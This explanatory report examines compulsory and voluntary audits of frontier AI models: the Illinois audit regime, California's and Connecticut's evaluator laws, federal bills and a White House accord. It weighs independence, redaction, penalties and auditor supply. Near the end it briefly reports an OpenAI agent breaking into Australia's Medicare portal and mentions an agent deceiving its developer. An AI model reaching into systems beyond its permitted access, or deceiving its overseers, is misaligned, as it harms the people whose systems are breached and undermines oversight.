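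Each of these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It must cover ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft, and uses outsiders to assess risks. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the Act does not define a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back.

The auditor checks whether the company has kept to its plan and met the related duties, such as publishing a report with each new model. The Act does not require the auditor to test models for dangerous abilities, although Kalkar and colleagues describe these as audits for "catastrophic risk assessments", which could suggest that it does. An auditor could complete its work from documents and interviews if they provided enough evidence.

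The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models.

The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict their notes and copies. Even with these limits, auditors get better access to documents than most evaluators have had, but the Act does not expressly entitle them to access the models.

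### What happens if a developer breaks its own plan

Suppose a developer's plan promises that outsiders will test the safeguards of each new model for three weeks before release. In March 2028 the developer is racing a competitor and releases a model after one week of testing. Its auditor discovers this in the autumn and delivers a report on 1 December. Under Illinois law, the following would happen:

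1. **The developer learns first.** The report must describe the breach, explain the reasons for it and include any recommendations. The Act does not require the auditor to warn the state, even if it thinks the model is dangerous, and the developer's confidentiality terms might forbid it to.
2. **The state and the public learn by 31 December.** The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. It must also send the redacted report to the state's attorney general and to its emergency management and homeland security agency.
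3. **The attorney general can sue.** A company that breaks its own plan faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Nobody else can sue under the Act.
4. **The model stays on sale.** Neither the agency nor the attorney general can use the Act to withdraw it. By the end of December, customers would have been using it for nine months.

The developer can redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It would struggle to justify hiding that it had cut the testing short, but it could more easily hide what the week of testing found. Readers would need those findings to judge how much the missing two weeks mattered. The attorney general might see no more than the public, because the audit provisions entitle the state only to a redacted copy.

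The state could hear of a violation sooner from employees who work on serious safety incidents. They may report it to the attorney general, and the developer may not punish them for doing so. If the model contributed to a "critical safety incident", the developer would have to report the incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act leaves other laws intact, so the attorney general could ask a court to halt sales if one of those laws gave grounds for it.

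The fine is a weak deterrent. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU can fine a developer up to 3% for refusing access to a model. Two extra weeks on the market could easily earn a leading developer more than $1 million. Publicity may matter more, particularly if business customers and insurers read the audits before signing contracts.

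### Evaluators without compulsory evaluations

California approved two laws on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the first, which gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). An applicant must show its expertise and methods, and the agency must consider how the applicant handles conflicts of interest. The agency must also create a procedure for suspending IVOs, for example if they misrepresent their work or have poor cybersecurity. But the law states explicitly that companies do not have to hire an IVO.

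Earlier versions of SB 813, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), were more ambitious. They would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

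This change removed a strong reason for developers to seek evaluation voluntarily. It also removed the risk that a lenient certifier could help a careless developer win in court. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, as the source of the bill.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law. From 2029 these auditors must register with the state. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they may not audit their own work, and an individual may not seek a job with the client during the audit. Someone who had a major role in the audited work as the client's employee must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but lawmakers dropped that rule, so an auditor can still hope that a mild report will lead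 to a job offer.

California's AB 1405 requires auditors to list what they could not assess and any important gaps in their access. Illinois does not expressly require this, although its auditors must describe their methods and the information they reviewed. Under AB 1405, however, the auditor gives the report only to the client, which does not have to publish it. A stronger law would combine California's rules on report contents with Illinois's rules on publication.

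The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of California's registry alone would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure equals CAISI's annual appropriation, though registration fees could cover much of California's cost.

Connecticut's pilot is one section of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers, and the law requires a separate evaluation of how the pilot works, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). The analysis calls the section "substantially similar" to one in an earlier bill. That earlier section was meant to test whether outside verifiers could help ensure that companies obey state laws on AI and data privacy, according to the Connecticut General Assembly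 (2026). Kalkar and colleagues report that a verified company can use its verification as supporting evidence in a civil case, which gives it some reason to volunteer.

Other states are more cautious. Virginia has ordered a study of IVOs, and a bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence. These measures could make later mandates easier to carry out, because a state that has already approved and supervised evaluators will know which are competent. But while evaluation is voluntary, the companies most likely to volunteer are those that expect a good result.

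### What the federal bills would add

The draft Great American AI Act, published in June 2026, outlines audits of frontier models every six months by IVOs that CAISI would license. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would require very large developers to undergo assessments every six months. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, would license the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues say that both proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks and would have evaluators verify that developers were reducing them. Verifying this would be harder than carrying out the compliance audit in Illinois.

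The federal Great American AI Act would override some state AI laws. Its effect on independent evaluation would depend on which state duties it removed and whether the audits it required were at least as demanding. The Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following designated federal rules, but only if those rules include audits at least roughly equivalent to the state's.

The American AI Security Act would make the government responsible for evaluating AI models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after substantial changes. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would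 have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension.

The Gottheimer-Lawler bill is the only measure in the table that would make release depend on an evaluator's findings. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. President Trump's June order provides for similar access, but developers take part voluntarily.

The bill lets a developer release a model if the government fails to finish its review on time. This prevents officials from blocking a product by doing nothing. But an agency without enough staff would let models through without a finished review, and an administration hostile to the law could weaken it by neglecting the reviews. Publishing a list of missed deadlines would make such neglect easier to spot.

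Neither bill is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, after which sponsors would have to introduce them again.

### Why the White House Accord is weaker

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also promises outside auditors. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

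Unlike the Illinois law, the Accord covers companies nationwide without waiting for Congress, and it does not have to wait until 2028. But it is voluntary, so a signatory that dismissed its auditor or hid a bad finding would break its promise but face no legal penalty under the Accord.

Signatories can also interpret what counts as keeping the promise. OpenAI, for example, has presented its embedded evaluators as meeting its commitments, even though it limits their work. Under Illinois law, however, a developer can't replace the annual compliance audit with research projects it prefers.

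### Private auditors or government testers

Supporters of private auditing want governments to define safety and approved specialists to check for it. In a statement that Fathom published when Connecticut passed its law, Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, described a model in which the government sets the outcomes, licensed experts verify them, and companies choose verification because it benefits them. A compulsory system would keep the first two parts but require companies to undergo verification.

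One argument for private auditors is that they can be faster and more skilled than a government agency. They can pay more, hire specialists for a single project and start work while a model is still in training. A full 60-day review by the NSA would take about as long as a leading developer goes between releases. But AISI's record suggests that a well-funded public body can match private evaluators, at least in cybersecurity.

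Private auditing also spreads power among several organisations. Officials stopped CAISI's public reports with one instruction. It would be harder to stop a dozen auditors from publishing if each had a legal duty to do so. Competing auditors might also notice different faults. But the advantage shrinks if one department licenses them all. Under both federal audit proposals, the Commerce Department or its testing centre would license the auditors, so an administration could threaten the licence of an auditor it disliked.

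Government testers can see secrets that private auditors cannot. They may know which weapons a hostile state is trying to build or which flaws in critical systems remain unrepaired. An evaluator without that knowledge could dismiss a model's dangerous answer as harmless or treat widely known information as a grave danger. Gottheimer argues that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The government could grant clearances to some auditors, but it would be more reluctant to share its most sensitive intelligence with firms that work for developers.

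The other argument for government testing is that voters can punish politicians who approve a dangerous model or block a useful one, but they can't remove a private auditor. This argument holds only if voters can find out what happened. An NSA review that stayed entirely secret would be less open to the public than a redacted audit from Illinois. Publishing the result and the reasons for any delay would give voters something to judge.

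A government laboratory is better suited to testing whether a model could help an enemy make a weapon, while a private auditor is better suited to checking whether a company followed its safety procedures throughout the year. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, respondents rated a mixed system at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms. The British committee's proposed bill would also divide the work between AISI and a regulator.

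### Are there enough auditors with reliable methods?

Compulsory audits would increase demand for the few qualified evaluators. If ten companies met Illinois's criteria, they would need ten audits a year. Under a federal system with audits every six months, they would need 20, and those audits would require more technical skill. An early mandate could therefore attract firms that understand auditing but know little about frontier models.

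Legislators can reply that people will not train as evaluators until the jobs exist. Illinois gave evaluators almost 18 months between the signing of its law and the start of the audits, which is long enough to recruit and train some staff. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators' skills independently, as forensic laboratories do with their analysts. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but does not assign a state body to approve them in advance. The state could reduce the risk of weak audits by accepting only evaluators that had passed an independent skills test.

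A shortage of specialists matters less for some audits than for others. An auditor can check whether a company held a promised safety meeting without knowing how to break a model's safeguards. A law could start with compliance audits and add technical tests as more specialists become available.

The lack of agreed methods for auditing frontier models is harder to fix with money. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but those standards come mainly from finance, and experts have not agreed how to prove that a frontier model is safe. California's registration law allows for this by requiring industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Two competent auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

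Kalkar and colleagues recommend that evaluators write down their questions and methods before they begin, and that each finding apply only to the version and use they examined. These rules would keep weak evidence from being treated as a general certificate of safety. They would not help an official who has to decide within days whether to allow a release, and the law would still need to specify what happens when the evidence is insufficient.

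Illinois largely avoids the scientific problem of assessing catastrophic risk by giving auditors the easier task of checking whether a company kept specific promises. Auditors can establish this quite reliably, but the value of their findings depends on what the company promised. Six-monthly audits of catastrophic risk would address the more important question, but their methods are less likely to give a dependable answer.

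### Could the audits become a formality?

An audit can produce a lot of paperwork without making a model safer. If the developer alone decides what evidence an evaluator sees, the evaluator is only "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them" (Smith, McKenzie and Jones, 2026, quoted in Kalkar and colleagues). Illinois reduces this risk by giving auditors a legal right to the materials they need and requiring a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls.

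The company's power to write its own plan is a bigger weakness. In the earlier example, the developer could respond to the audit by cutting the testing promised in its plan from three weeks to one. It would have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days, but the Act does not require anyone to approve it. The next auditor could then find full compliance, even though the developer had become less careful. The threat of a fine could also lead cautious lawyers to replace exact promises with vague ones.

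Publication should limit this behaviour somewhat, because journalists and customers can compare plans and ask why one company tests less than its rivals. The state agency must also report every year from 2029 and may recommend changes to the law. Minimum requirements, such as a shortest testing period or a list of risks that every developer must examine, would be more dependable. Legislators would have to update these requirements often, or give that task to a regulator.

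Developers might also gain too much influence over their auditors. Illinois bans payments that depend on the result, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The Act does not define "financial interest", so a court might or might not disqualify Accenture, for example, from auditing Anthropic, whose models it uses and helps other firms adopt. California's registration law is clearer, because it bars auditors with any business relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

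The pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would go further by preventing developers from choosing or paying their own auditors, but developers could still try to influence the standards. SB 813 requires California's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The state needs the engineers' knowledge, and competition between the companies may stop any one of them from dominating. But the companies could all favour standards that are cheap to meet, so the agency should publish their submissions and explain which advice it followed.

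### What compulsory audits may miss

Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft bill Anthropic proposed to Congress used similar figures. Such thresholds keep auditors focused on the worst dangers, but they exclude harm that affects many people in separate, smaller incidents.

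Reporting laws may also exclude serious warnings. OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal but caused no known injury or large financial loss, so a similar breach would probably not trigger Illinois's 72-hour reporting duty. It might if the agent had deceived its developer in a way that clearly increased the risk of a catastrophe.

Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluation should depend on how people use a model. The same model might draft one company's emails and screen another's job applicants, and only the second use may need an outside check. In a survey they cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function, so an audit of a few developers would miss most of the places where AI affects people.

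Lawmakers still have good reasons to begin with catastrophic risks. Frontier developers are few, the possible harm is severe, and spreading scarce evaluators across every business that uses AI would leave little time for each business. Existing laws on discrimination and consumer protection also cover some everyday harms, but an injured person may be unable to prove a violation without seeing how the system works.

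Kalkar and colleagues describe such a problem in Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency relied on an outside company for data about its algorithm. The agency failed to give state auditors complete and credible data on time, which impeded their work. Compulsory audits of government agencies and employers would face the same problem unless the law also required developers to share what the auditors need. Connecticut's pilot is a low-stakes opportunity to test such a rule, because it concerns ordinary compliance with AI and privacy laws and involves no more than five verifiers.
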